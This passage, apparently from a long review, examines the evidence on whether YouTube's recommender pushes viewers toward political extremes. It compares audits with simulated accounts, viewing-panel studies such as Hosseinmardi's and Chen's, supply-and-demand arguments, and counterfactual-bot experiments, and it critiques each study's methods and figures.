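In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) set out to study what YouTube recommends to users with no watch history. They argue that audits of viewers with established tastes can't show these default recommendations. The defaults also matter to regulators, because European Union law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders.

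The researchers ran more than 12,000 sessions between 17 January and 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of France's presidential election. Each session used a new browser with no cookies. A program opened the French "National News" section, chose a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and let autoplay pick the next four. It also recorded around 20 suggestions beside each video, 1.31 million in total. The researchers labelled the 1,000 sources that YouTube recommended most, which accounted for about 90% of the suggestions.

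| Source of the suggested video | Beside the first video | Beside the fifth video |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| Radio stations | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators and politicians' own channels | 51,000 | 65,000 |

Suggestions for established news organizations fell by 28.6% over the five videos, while those for YouTube creators and politicians rose by 27.5%. Figeac and his colleagues conclude that YouTube systematically favours its own creators over professional journalism, but this is too strong, because even beside the fifth video established outlets had about 150,000 suggestions, compared with 65,000 for creators. Some shift away from established outlets was also likely because the program started in a section that YouTube reserves for news and then followed autoplay out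 of it.

The researchers gave a political label only to politicians and people clearly affiliated with a party. Almost all the recommended videos with such a label came from the far left or the far right. The moderate left, the centre and the moderate right received only a few hundred suggestions each. The share from the far left and far right was already this high beside the first video, and it changed little over the next four. If YouTube led viewers towards the extremes by stages, that share should have grown with each step.

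The size of the imbalance is uncertain. In their main text the researchers count 444,116 far-left and 150,927 far-right suggestions, which together exceed the 303,000 they attribute to YouTube creators and politicians of every kind. Their statistical model uses about 88,000 far-left and 15,000 far-right suggestions. The far left and far right dominate on either count, but the ratio of far-left to far-right suggestions is about three to one in the main text and about six to one in the model.

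Watching a politician's video also led to more suggestions from the same part of the political spectrum. After a far-right video, the odds that another suggestion would be far-right rose about 14-fold. The equivalent increase for the far left was about sevenfold. The increases for the moderate left and the centre were larger still, but the researchers advise caution because those figures come from only five and two channels respectively.

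The scarcity of moderate channels might also explain the whole pattern. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the researchers class as far left, may have appeared so often because he has a busy and popular YouTube channel, while centrist politicians mostly appeared on television, where the study counted them under the broadcaster. Figeac and his colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether YouTube was amplifying the extremes or reflecting what was available.

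Starting in the News section also limits how well the study can test the first claim. Someone who opens the news three months before an election is already looking for politics, even if not for Mélenchon. The "far-left" and "far-right" labels in the study also refer to a politician's party. Mélenchon was a leading presidential candidate, and a campaign speech by him is very different from the Holocaust denial that YouTube recommended to Tufekci.

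### Simulated accounts with political tastes

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, tried to address the gap that critics had found in the logged-out audits. They gave 100,000 simulated accounts a viewing history, then recorded what YouTube recommended to them. The accounts weren't signed in to Google, but YouTube can use cookies to personalize a browser's recommendations.

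The researchers first had to decide how left-wing or right-wing each video was. They found people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known figures on the left (L) and right (R) those people followed. The video's slant was:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The slant scale runs from −1 to +1. If the people who shared a video followed 45 right-wing figures and 5 left-wing ones, its slant is +0.8. The researchers called videos at +0.6 or above "very right" and those below −0.6 "very left", with left, centre and right in between. They used only videos with more than 12 such follows, so that no score depended on one person's tweet.

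Each account then watched 100 random videos from one of the five categories, for 30 seconds each. After that the program recorded the account's home page. It also opened one of the training videos and followed the Up Next suggestions for 20 steps.

The home pages matched the accounts' politics fairly closely. The first recommended video was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the shares fell to 48% and 33.6%. But about 16% of the very-left accounts got a right-leaning video first, and about 8% of the very-right accounts got a left-leaning one.

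Up Next had a smaller effect. For the very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first step, and after 20 steps it was 37% above that starting level. The very-left accounts saw no lasting rise. A steady descent would instead raise the share a little at each step.

The researchers then tested the second claim, that the videos became more extreme. The average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. They judged these shifts too small to matter and found no shift among the moderate accounts.

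This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, slant measures who shares a video, not what is in it. If only right-wing people share both a campaign speech and a Holocaust-denial video, both score close to +1, and moving from one to the other barely changes the average. Second, the researchers calculated each account's average only from videos in its own category. A centre account's average included only videos between −0.2 and +0.2, so it would stay in that range even if half the account's recommendations were for far-right channels.

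Their other test avoids both problems. It counted how often YouTube suggested 4,150 channels that earlier researchers, including Horta Ribeiro and Ledwich, had put in categories such as conspiracy, alt-right and White Identitarian. The accounts had not been trained on any of these channels. The channels made up 1.2% of suggestions at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. The decline may not be real, because the lists covered fewer of the channels that appeared at later steps.

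Although these percentages are low, 36.1% of the accounts came across at least one such channel, because the chances add up over a long trail. If there were a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of viewers would come across at least one problematic channel. Very-right accounts met these channels slightly more often than the other accounts. Over the whole trail, the channels made up about 1.4% of suggestions to very-right accounts, compared with 1.0% for centre accounts.

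Haroon and colleagues also used "problematic" broadly, including the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists and religious conservatives. Earlier studies had placed Joe Rogan, anti-capitalist lecturers and Ben Shapiro in these categories, so an account that encountered such a channel had not necessarily come near white nationalism. The results therefore give modest support to the first claim, if "extreme" is defined generously. For the second claim, they show a doubling over ten steps from a very low starting point.

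The study's figures also depend on how the accounts behaved during training. YouTube takes viewing time into account, and leaving each video after 30 seconds suggests boredom. Even small differences in watch time changed the recommendations in the earlier test of YouTube Shorts, so accounts that watched whole speeches might have received stronger recommendations.

Haroon and his colleagues also trained groups of about 30 accounts to watch only Fox News or only MSNBC. The first video recommended to these accounts almost always matched the channel's politics but usually came from another channel. Fox News supplied 21 of the 176 videos on its viewers' home pages. This suggests that YouTube was responding to the general political leaning of what the accounts watched, and not only to the channel.

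### Does YouTube lean left or right?

Haroon and his colleagues also suggest that the recommender leans to the right. Besides the results for the very-right accounts, they point to the centre accounts, for which about 44% of first recommendations on the home page leaned right and about a quarter leaned left. Accounts that watched a balanced mix of very-left and very-right videos also got home pages that leaned heavily right. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), called the right-wing tilt "only suggestive" because it didn't show up clearly in all the models. It also reported that right-leaning accounts were substantially harder to bring back to a balanced home page than left-leaning ones.

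*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, by Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, was published in the same year as Haroon's paper. According to Chouaki and colleagues, the researchers found that YouTube's recommendations can pull people away from extreme videos, and that they skew left even for someone with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had also found that YouTube favoured left-leaning and centrist channels. The French study found a tilt towards both ends of the political spectrum and away from the centre.

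These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured bias against different baselines. Suppose right-leaning channels upload 60% of new political videos, but left-leaning ones get 60% of the views. A recommender that splits its suggestions evenly then favours the left relative to uploads and the right relative to views. Ledwich and Zaitsev compared the recommendations each group of channels received with those it gave. Haroon's team compared accounts with one another and with an even split between left and right.

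The researchers also sorted videos differently. Ledwich and Zaitsev put CNN among the partisan left, along with independent commentators such as The Young Turks, so any preference for big broadcasters would partly appear in their results as a preference for the left. Haroon's method would place a CNN report according to who shared it on Twitter. Under either method, a lean to one side doesn't show that YouTube recommends extreme videos, since a recommender could heavily favour Fox News or CNN without ever suggesting white nationalist videos.

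### What people read on other sites

All these audits treat a new browser as having no history. Real people seldom come to YouTube that way, because Google collects information about what they do elsewhere on the web. Chouaki and his colleagues cite research that found Google's trackers on 72% of websites, and news sites carry more trackers than most. Their experiment with news articles produced only the first results of a larger study.

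The full design has six groups of simulated accounts. Four groups each read articles from outlets of one political leaning (extreme left, left, right or extreme right), a fifth reads articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has labelled misinformation, and the sixth reads nothing. The accounts repeat the reading on five consecutive days. So far the researchers have reported only on misinformation and have left the political comparison for later work.

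Their measure compares the title and transcript of each recommended video with false claims that PolitiFact has checked. Any video that closely resembles a claim scores highly, whether it argues that vaccines contain microchips or shows a doctor repeating that claim to refute it. The small rise they found when the browser allowed tracking could therefore mean that YouTube recommended more false videos, more corrections or more news. The researchers report no test of whether the rise could be due to chance.

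If larger experiments confirm the effect, it would complicate the first claim. YouTube might show a person conspiracy videos because of articles they had read on another site, even if they had never searched for such videos on YouTube. The audit would count the videos as unsought, although YouTube would be responding to an interest the person had already shown.

### Why a program is not a viewer

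The programs in these audits moved through YouTube by fixed rules, which differ from one study to the next:

| Study | When | Viewing history | What the program did | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May–July 2019 | None | Followed five random links on a map of recommendations | 1 and 2 |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | 2019 | None | Recorded suggestions without following them | 1 |
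| Figeac and colleagues | January–April 2022 | None at the start | Let autoplay choose four videos | 1 and 2 |
| Haroon and colleagues | First version posted March 2022 | 100 videos from one political category | Followed Up Next for 20 steps | 1 and 2 |
| Chouaki and colleagues | Published 2026 | One sports video, plus articles on other sites | Recorded the home page | 1 |

Like Chaslot's program, audits that automatically follow suggestions can't show how many people would do the same. If a viewer accepts Up Next half the time, the chance that she accepts ten suggestions in a row is about one in 1,000. The program would always reach an extreme channel that appears only at the tenth step, but she almost never would. Haroon and his colleagues accept this limitation and describe their results as the effects that would emerge if people followed the recommendations.

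YouTube's ranking network takes ignored suggestions into account, so someone who passes over three conspiracy videos may be offered fewer of them. A program that plays whatever comes next signals interest in every video, so its own behavior may be creating the path of recommendations it follows.

Accepting every suggestion is realistic for some viewers, such as those who fall asleep with autoplay on or leave YouTube running while they cook. The French study simulates this kind of viewing. But these viewers pay little attention, so their hours of viewing may be weak evidence of what they believe.

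A systematic review of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content concluded that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content", and noted that researchers' restricted access to YouTube weakens their methods. The word "can" is about right for such audits, which can show that a path exists and roughly how often a program that follows suggestions will come across it.

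Real viewers can decline recommendations, which may lead them to milder or more extreme videos than the programs reach. A viewer who sees 20 suggestions may choose the most extreme of them, or ignore them all and search for something more extreme. The Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People* describes a later experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which programs copied real people's histories and then watched only recommended videos. On average, the programs watched less partisan material than the people themselves went on to watch. The gap was larger for people who watched a lot of partisan videos, whom audits are least able to imitate.

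## Records of what real people watched

Several teams have used viewing records to test whether people watch more extreme material than they would choose on their own. The records come from volunteers who let software log the pages they open.

### How much far-right video people watched

The largest set of viewing records comes from a panel run by the market-research company Nielsen. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans who opened YouTube on a computer between January 2016 and December 2019. Together they watched videos about 21 million times.

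The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six classes: far left, left, centre, anti-woke, right and far right. They took the labels from two earlier audits, one by Horta Ribeiro's team and one by Ledwich and Zaitsev, and counted as far right the channels those audits had called alt-right. "Anti-woke" covers channels that define themselves mainly by opposing progressive movements, including most of the Intellectual Dark Web.

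About a fifth of the videos had disappeared by the time the researchers looked them up, including everything from Alex Jones's Infowars channel, which YouTube had terminated. The team trained a model to predict a missing video's category from what its viewer had watched and read around that time. They counted only high-confidence predictions, so their totals for far-right viewing are probably too low.

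News of every kind made up 11% of viewing time, and the 974 labelled channels about 3%. Far-right channels rose from 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, and anti-woke channels from 0.31% to 1.02%. But the group whose political viewing was mostly far-right, about one user in 2,000, shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, so a slightly smaller audience was watching for longer.

In a typical month, members of the far-right and anti-woke audiences watched up to almost twice as much as members of the left, centre or right audiences. Neal Mohan's claim that extreme videos have no disproportionate effect on watch time therefore fits total watch time better than watch time per viewer. A recommender that maximized watch time would have had a reason to keep offering extreme videos to people who already liked them.

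### How viewers reached the videos

For each video, Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at the page the person had opened just before it:

| Page before the video | Far right | Anti-woke | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| YouTube home page | 7.9% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| A channel's own page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
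| Another website | 41.3% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Other | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on the recommender, although one would expect them to if it had favoured the far right. Left-leaning videos got a larger share of their views from people who had just watched something else on YouTube, and far-right videos got more from other websites.

The researchers conclude that people were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. Those other sources include the home page, although YouTube chooses much of what appears there. About 44% of far-right views came from either the home page or a previous video, and so could have come from a recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the method attributes a view to another website if the person had that site open in one tab while YouTube was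 playing in another. It could also be lower, since people don't always follow a recommendation when they go from one video to the next.

The panel also can't show which videos YouTube offered but people ignored. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) points out that all such studies have this limit.

Viewers of far-right channels were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. When people opened a right-wing or far-right video straight after reading a news site, that site was also right-wing or far-right about half the time. This suggests that they would have found such material without YouTube. But the records don't show whether they came to the videos or the websites first, so some of them may have discovered sites like Breitbart through YouTube.

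### Whether viewing drifted

If recommendations pulled people steadily towards the extremes, far-right videos should become more common the longer a person watches. To check, the researchers divided each person's viewing into sessions, ending one when the person left YouTube for more than an hour after a video. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. They were also less common in long sessions than in short ones. Four-fifths of sessions consisted of a single video, so in most sessions recommendations had little chance to draw viewers towards the extremes.

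This is good evidence that viewers don't typically move toward more extreme videos within one evening. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because an average can hide movement in both directions. If a hundred fans start with their favourite far-right host and finish with music, the average won't reveal ten other people who start with music and finish with the host.

A slower drift would show up as changes in viewing from month to month. Of the people who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month, about 2% mainly watched far-right ones the next. About 6% of those who mainly watched far-right channels moved the other way. The researchers take this as evidence that anti-woke channels were not a gateway to the far right. But the anti-woke audience was larger, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than the percentages suggest.

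One result does fit the idea that watching political videos leads people to watch more of them. People who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later increased their far-right viewing by about 30 seconds a day more than similar people who had never watched more than one political video of the same kind in a session. The equivalent increase for anti-woke videos was almost twice that for other kinds. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people who watch four such videos in a row may already have been becoming more interested in them.

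### Who watches extremist channels

Hosseinmardi and colleagues knew little about their panel beyond browsing and demographic details. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, combined viewing records with surveys of the same people's attitudes. They recruited 1,181 Americans through the polling company YouGov, oversampling heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed resentment of women or racial minorities, and weighted the results to resemble the adult population. Between July and December 2020, a browser extension logged the pages these people opened and saved a copy of each video page, so the researchers could see what YouTube had recommended beside the video.

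The researchers compiled two lists of potentially harmful channels. The 290 extremist channels include those of Stefan Molyneux and of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. The 322 "alternative" channels include those of Steven Crowder, Candace Owens and Joe Rogan. Rogan alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent watching the alternative channels.

About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched one from an extremist channel, compared with 44% for mainstream news. Most of the 6% watched very little, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. For alternative channels, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time.

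The 0.6% is about seven people in a sample of 1,181, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The general pattern is still credible, because Hosseinmardi's much larger panel also found a small and devoted far-right audience. Views of mainstream news were concentrated too, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of them.

People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of those channels' views. Viewers who subscribed to none watched them for an average of 0.04 minutes a week, or about two and a half seconds.

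Participants' attitudes in a 2018 survey also predicted what they watched in 2020. The survey measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions such as whether women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. For an otherwise typical participant, the researchers' model predicts 0.08 minutes a week of extremist videos at the bottom of the scale and 51 minutes at the top. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but only when the researchers left sexism out of the model. The two attitudes were so closely related that the study provides little evidence about which matters more.

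Because the survey came first, videos watched in 2020 can't have caused those answers, but videos watched in 2016 might have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have introduced some participants to extreme channels, and deepened their resentment, before the survey.

### How often recommendations led there

Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a definition strict enough to count. They began with every occasion on which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, and then added conditions one at a time:

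| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| This was a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up on an extremist channel, and these cases made up 0.002% of video visits. The definition is broad enough to include going from a cooking video to a Joe Rogan interview, but it excludes what people watch after they subscribe. Suppose Daniel follows one recommendation to an extremist channel, subscribes, and watches it for 200 hours. The study counts one rabbit-hole event and treats the 200 hours as the viewing of a subscriber who chose the channel. If he had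 already subscribed in 2017, it counts no event.

Less reassuringly, people in the same study with no known subscription to an extremist channel saw about 55% of all recommendations for such channels. They also accounted for about half of the cases in which someone followed one. Many were probably already watching an extremist video when they saw the recommendation, because 41% of the suggestions beside those videos were for extremist channels. Some may also have had subscriptions that the extension missed, since it could detect a subscription only when the person watched the channel.

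YouTube very rarely recommended extremist channels alongside ordinary videos, which made up 97% of viewing. The 2020 records are therefore evidence against the claim that YouTube commonly recommended extreme videos to people who hadn't looked for them. They also show that once someone opened an extreme video, YouTube often recommended others.

### How a small share can be many people

These small percentages could still represent many people. If Chen's figures held for all of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States, 1.0% of them, or 2.5 million people, would have followed a recommendation from a milder video to an extremist channel in about five months, without subscribing to any such channel.

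Most of them would probably have lost interest. If one in 1,000 became a committed follower, that would be 2,500 people, or one adult in 100,000. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but researchers could easily miss an effect of this size. A sample of 1,181 people would have only about a one in 85 chance of including one of these followers. Even Hosseinmardi's panel of 309,813 would be expected to include only three, and its browsing records would not distinguish them from people who had found the channel on their own.

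The starting figure is also uncertain because it rests on about a dozen participants. The true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who counted more directly, found that about 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right video on a computer in an average month between 2016 and 2019.

This means that rabbit holes could be rare even if YouTube radicalized thousands of people, but it doesn't show that the 2,500 exist. A fair count would also subtract people like Caleb Cain, whom recommendations eventually led away from extremism.

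### Real accounts, assigned clicks

Viewing records reflect both what YouTube offered and what people chose. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*. In autumn 2020 they asked 1,639 American users to sign in to their own accounts, open one of 24 starting videos and follow the recommendations from there. Some participants clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first recommendation. All the accounts had real histories, but the second group's clicks did not depend on their tastes.

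*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), the researchers' summary of the published version, separates three effects that people often confuse. In an echo chamber, recommendations differ according to the viewer's politics, while in a rabbit hole they follow the politics of the current video. A radicalization pathway is a rabbit hole in which the videos also become more extreme.

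The researchers found a slight echo chamber, but only among people who chose freely. Republicans in that group saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than everyone else, and the difference disappeared under the fixed rules. That disappearance fits YouTube's account of Up Next, in which the current video matters more than the viewer's history. The researchers found strong evidence of rabbit holes as they defined them, because the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next one. On average, they found no radicalization pathways.

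YouTube's recommendations narrowed as people followed them, and drifted towards moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. Both effects seem to have been modest, though the summary gives no figures for either. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022), describes the gap between what liberals and conservatives were shown as "small", but notes that it grew with each step. The Markup quotes the researchers as calling the narrowing a "(very) mild ideological echo chamber".

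A drift towards moderately conservative videos is hard to reconcile with the claim that the recommender pushes everyone further in the direction they already lean. It agrees with Haroon's finding of a tilt to the right and conflicts with the studies that found a tilt to the left. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample. Each followed recommendations for only one session, so the study can't show the effects of watching for months.

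Brown and colleagues report strong evidence of rabbit holes in the same months in which Chen and colleagues found almost none, because the two teams used the term differently. Chen's team counted moves to more extreme channels, while Brown's team counted runs of similar videos on any subject, such as gardening.

### Supply and demand

If people mostly watch extreme channels because they want to, it is still unclear why so many began to do so in the 2010s. *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) proposes an explanation based on supply and demand.

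On the supply side, YouTube made political video very cheap to produce. One person with a laptop can make an hour-long video in an hour, and fans can pay the maker directly. Jordan Peterson received more than $33,000 a month through the donation site Patreon before he closed his account. On the demand side, Munger and Phillips argue that an audience for far-right views already existed, but that television had never catered for it. They point to men out of work, people with few friends, and office workers who can listen through headphones all day. In their account, the recommender contributed mainly by matching these people with videos that suited them.

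The account's prediction differs from Tufekci's. If far-right videos create their own audience, more videos should bring more viewers, but if the audience came first, viewers should leave when videos closer to their taste appear. Munger and Phillips tested this with view counts for 35 right-wing channels, which they divided into conservatives, the alt-lite and the alt-right. Views of the alt-lite and alt-right rose until 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, although these channels were uploading more than before. Views of conservative channels such as Ben Shapiro's held steady or grew. The alt-lite and alt-right decline began well over a year before January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often.

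These view counts are suggestive, but they don't show when the views happened. The researchers credited each video's views to the month of its upload. When they counted again in May 2020, conservative channels' old videos had gained so many more views that the earlier trends were hard to see. The Nielsen panel provides a partial check. It also shows that the devoted far-right audience stopped growing after late 2016, but time spent on far-right channels nearly doubled by 2019.

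Horta Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, raised two objections to an early version of the paper. First, YouTube had banned the alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, so the apparent decline might reflect bans and a move to other sites. But banned channels disappear from every year of the data, so their absence could distort the trend in either direction. Second, if the audience already existed, it should have gone straight to the alt-right once the videos appeared. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had instead found commenters moving there from milder channels over time, which looks more like recruitment.

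His second objection is about where demand comes from. Suppose a lonely young man wants advice about his life. Many video makers could give it, but the one he happens to find also argues that feminism has ruined society. A year later he searches for anti-feminist videos by name. A panel that starts then will record his strong preference for them, but not that he acquired it from a video maker. Tufekci makes the same point with her restaurant comparison.

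Munger later moved some way towards this view, arguing in *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) that "demand creates its own supply". Creators see their views, likes and comments and adapt their videos to whatever does well, so audiences and creators radicalize each other. On this account, watch time can matter even if the recommender rarely leads a moderate viewer to an extreme channel, because creators may respond to the numbers YouTube shows them by making angrier videos.

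### Who leads, the creators or the audience?

Chandio and Nithyanand tried to test that feedback with the year of viewing records they had collected alongside their two surveys. Participants whose views had become more extreme watched 34 channels unusually intensively and 203 channels less intensively than expected. The researchers compared everything the two sets of channels had uploaded and found 40% more angry language in the first set.

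The favoured channels included CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show. News channels made up 70% of them, against 34% of the comparison group, which had more entertainment channels, such as Kelly Clarkson's. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference between news and light entertainment.

The researchers then measured how angry the uploaded videos and the watched videos were each day. They used a Granger test to check whether past values of one series improved forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past could provide. For example, if Monday's uploads help predict Thursday's viewing, even after allowing for Monday's viewing, then uploads "Granger-cause" viewing. The researchers ran the test in both directions, for six kinds of language, and for both people whose views had become more extreme and people whose views had not changed.

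Among the people who became more extreme, the levels of anger, language about power, and language about outsiders in uploaded videos predicted the levels in the videos they watched later. Viewing predicted later uploads only for anger, with a lag of three days. The researchers conclude that creators mostly lead viewers, but that with anger the influence seems to go both ways, as Munger's account would suggest.

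The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers ran 24 tests, and six were statistically significant. About one should be significant by chance, but for each test they reported whichever lag gave the strongest result. If they tried lags of one to five days and the results were independent, chance would produce about five significant results. The number expected by chance is lower than that because neighbouring lags give similar results, but it is probably more than one.

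The test also can't rule out a common cause. After Russia invaded Ukraine, broadcasters used angrier language and people watched angrier videos, and the invasion could explain both changes without either influencing the other. The 52 viewers can't have influenced CNN by themselves, so the loop is plausible only if they represent a much larger audience that the study didn't observe.

### What the records leave out

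| Study | Period | What it recorded | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | January 2016–December 2019 | Pages that 309,813 people opened on computers | Phones; recommendations that people ignored |
| Chen and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Pages that 1,181 people opened, and the recommendations on them | Phones; browsers other than Chrome and Firefox |
| Brown and colleagues | Autumn 2020 | Recommendations to 1,639 signed-in users in one session | Ordinary viewing; anyone not signed in |
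| Munger and Phillips | January 2013–November 2018 | View counts for 35 channels | Who watched, and when |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | August 2021–August 2022 | Viewing by 338 people, with two surveys | Devices without tracking; views before 2021 |

The largest gap in these records is viewing on phones. According to Google data cited by Munger and Phillips, 60% of YouTube viewing took place on mobile devices by January 2018. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40% of people in a separate mobile panel used YouTube each month, compared with 20% in the desktop panel. They cite research showing that people read and watch more news on computers than on phones, which would mean desktop records overstate political viewing. But recommendations may have more influence on someone watching in bed with autoplay on than on someone at a desk, and none of these studies tests that.

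The two browser studies are less affected by signed-out viewing, because their software logs pages whether or not the person has signed in. It would still miss videos watched on a shared living-room television.

Nobody has comparable records for individual viewers from before January 2016, nearly four years after YouTube began choosing suggestions by watch time. Outsiders therefore can't compare the same people's viewing before and after the 2012 change, which would be the most natural test of whether watch time was to blame. Chen and colleagues note that people susceptible to extreme channels may already have subscribed to them by 2020. If so, a person whom the recommender drew in during 2015 would appear in all these datasets as someone who already knew what he wanted to watch.

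## Experiments that isolate the recommender's effect

Viewing records can't show whether YouTube's recommender created a viewer's taste or served one the viewer already had. Experiments come closer to answering this because researchers change one thing, such as the list of suggested videos, and compare the results with the results when it stays the same.

### What would the viewer have watched otherwise?

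A recommender's effect is the difference between what someone watched with it and what the same person would have watched without it. Nobody can observe what they would have watched, which researchers call the counterfactual, so experiments estimate it, usually from a similar person or account that got different recommendations.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks isn't enough to measure a recommender's effect. Suppose a shopper goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. A click count credits the recommender with that page view, but someone who needs gloves may also need a hat and might have searched for one anyway. Such counts had suggested that recommenders generate roughly 10 to 30% of a website's activity, and the researchers thought the true share could be much lower. Mohan's 70%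 figure for YouTube has the same weakness.

"Without the recommender" can also mean several things. YouTube could show Daniel no suggestions at all, show everyone the same popular videos, or keep personalizing his suggestions but train the recommender on a different objective. He would probably watch something different in each case. The experiments below use different comparisons, so their results can differ without contradicting one another.

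### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi et al. ran the University of Pennsylvania experiment in which programs copied real people's histories. It took place in early 2023 and worked like this:

1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from the browsing record of a real person in a Nielsen panel.
2. Four bots, signed in to Google accounts with no viewing history, watched the first 60 in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
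3. One bot went on to watch the person's other 60 videos. The other three stopped copying. One always played the top video in the Up Next panel, one picked at random from the first 30 videos there, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the home page.
4. The researchers compared the politics of the last 60 videos that each bot watched.

They did this for 125 people, usually more than once each, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. They chose 93 of the 125 for their far-right viewing. Such viewers made up only about 1% of the available histories, so a random sample would have included hardly any.

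The researchers gave each video its channel's partisan score. The average score was zero, and higher scores were further right. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores typically vary, was 0.08. The researchers called a channel far-right if it scored above 0.16, which is two standard deviations above the average.

People watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the bot that took the top Up Next video, 0.016 for the one that picked at random from the panel and 0.047 for the one that used the home page. The gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 a person watched, so it would be 0.06 to 0.09 wider, or about one standard deviation, for someone who had watched 30 of them than for someone who had watched none. The preprint by Hosseinmardi et al. reports a small gap for centrist viewers,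 with an effect size below 0.2.

The gap also didn't change over the 60 videos, which counts against the claim that recommendations become steadily more extreme. The results were similar for viewers of far-left channels, and when the bots copying the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three most-watched channels. The subscription test matters because subscribers account for most viewing of extremist channels.

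The experiment also helps explain an earlier finding from Nielsen's viewing records that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. After such a burst, real people generally watched more partisan videos than the bots that relied on recommendations. Hosseinmardi et al. conclude that the burst reflects a change in the person's taste and that the recommender doesn't overreact to it.

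This experiment is the best evidence against the claim that YouTube leads people to watch more extreme material than they would choose on their own. But the real people in it had used YouTube with its recommender, so it compares a person using recommendations with recommendations alone. It doesn't show what the person would have watched without any recommendations, which is the comparison that would test the claim directly.

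Suppose Daniel's Up Next panel always contains 19 mild videos and one extreme one, and he always clicks the extreme one. A bot that picks at random would usually get a mild video, and the researchers would attribute the difference to Daniel's preferences. That is partly right because he chose the video, but he might never have seen it without the panel. The researchers would also count any taste he had developed from earlier recommendations as his own.

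The researchers describe other limits. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to 10 minutes, which compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The panel covered only desktop computers. The results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, and the researchers believe nobody can recreate the earlier version to test it.

### How quickly YouTube drops an old interest

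Hosseinmardi et al. also tested whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to people who have lost interest in them. Their bots copied the viewing histories of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history.

The sidebar suggestions became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, however long the bot had spent on far-right channels. The average home page suggestion also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90. The home page changed more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. This difference between the sidebar and the home page fits YouTube's account of the signals it relies on in each place.

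Thirty videos could be one evening for a heavy viewer or a month for someone who watches one a day. Real people's recommendations may also take longer to change than the bots' did, because the bots switched completely. Someone who is losing interest in a far-right host probably still clicks on him occasionally, and each click is a reason for YouTube to recommend him again.

### Five videos on a copy of YouTube

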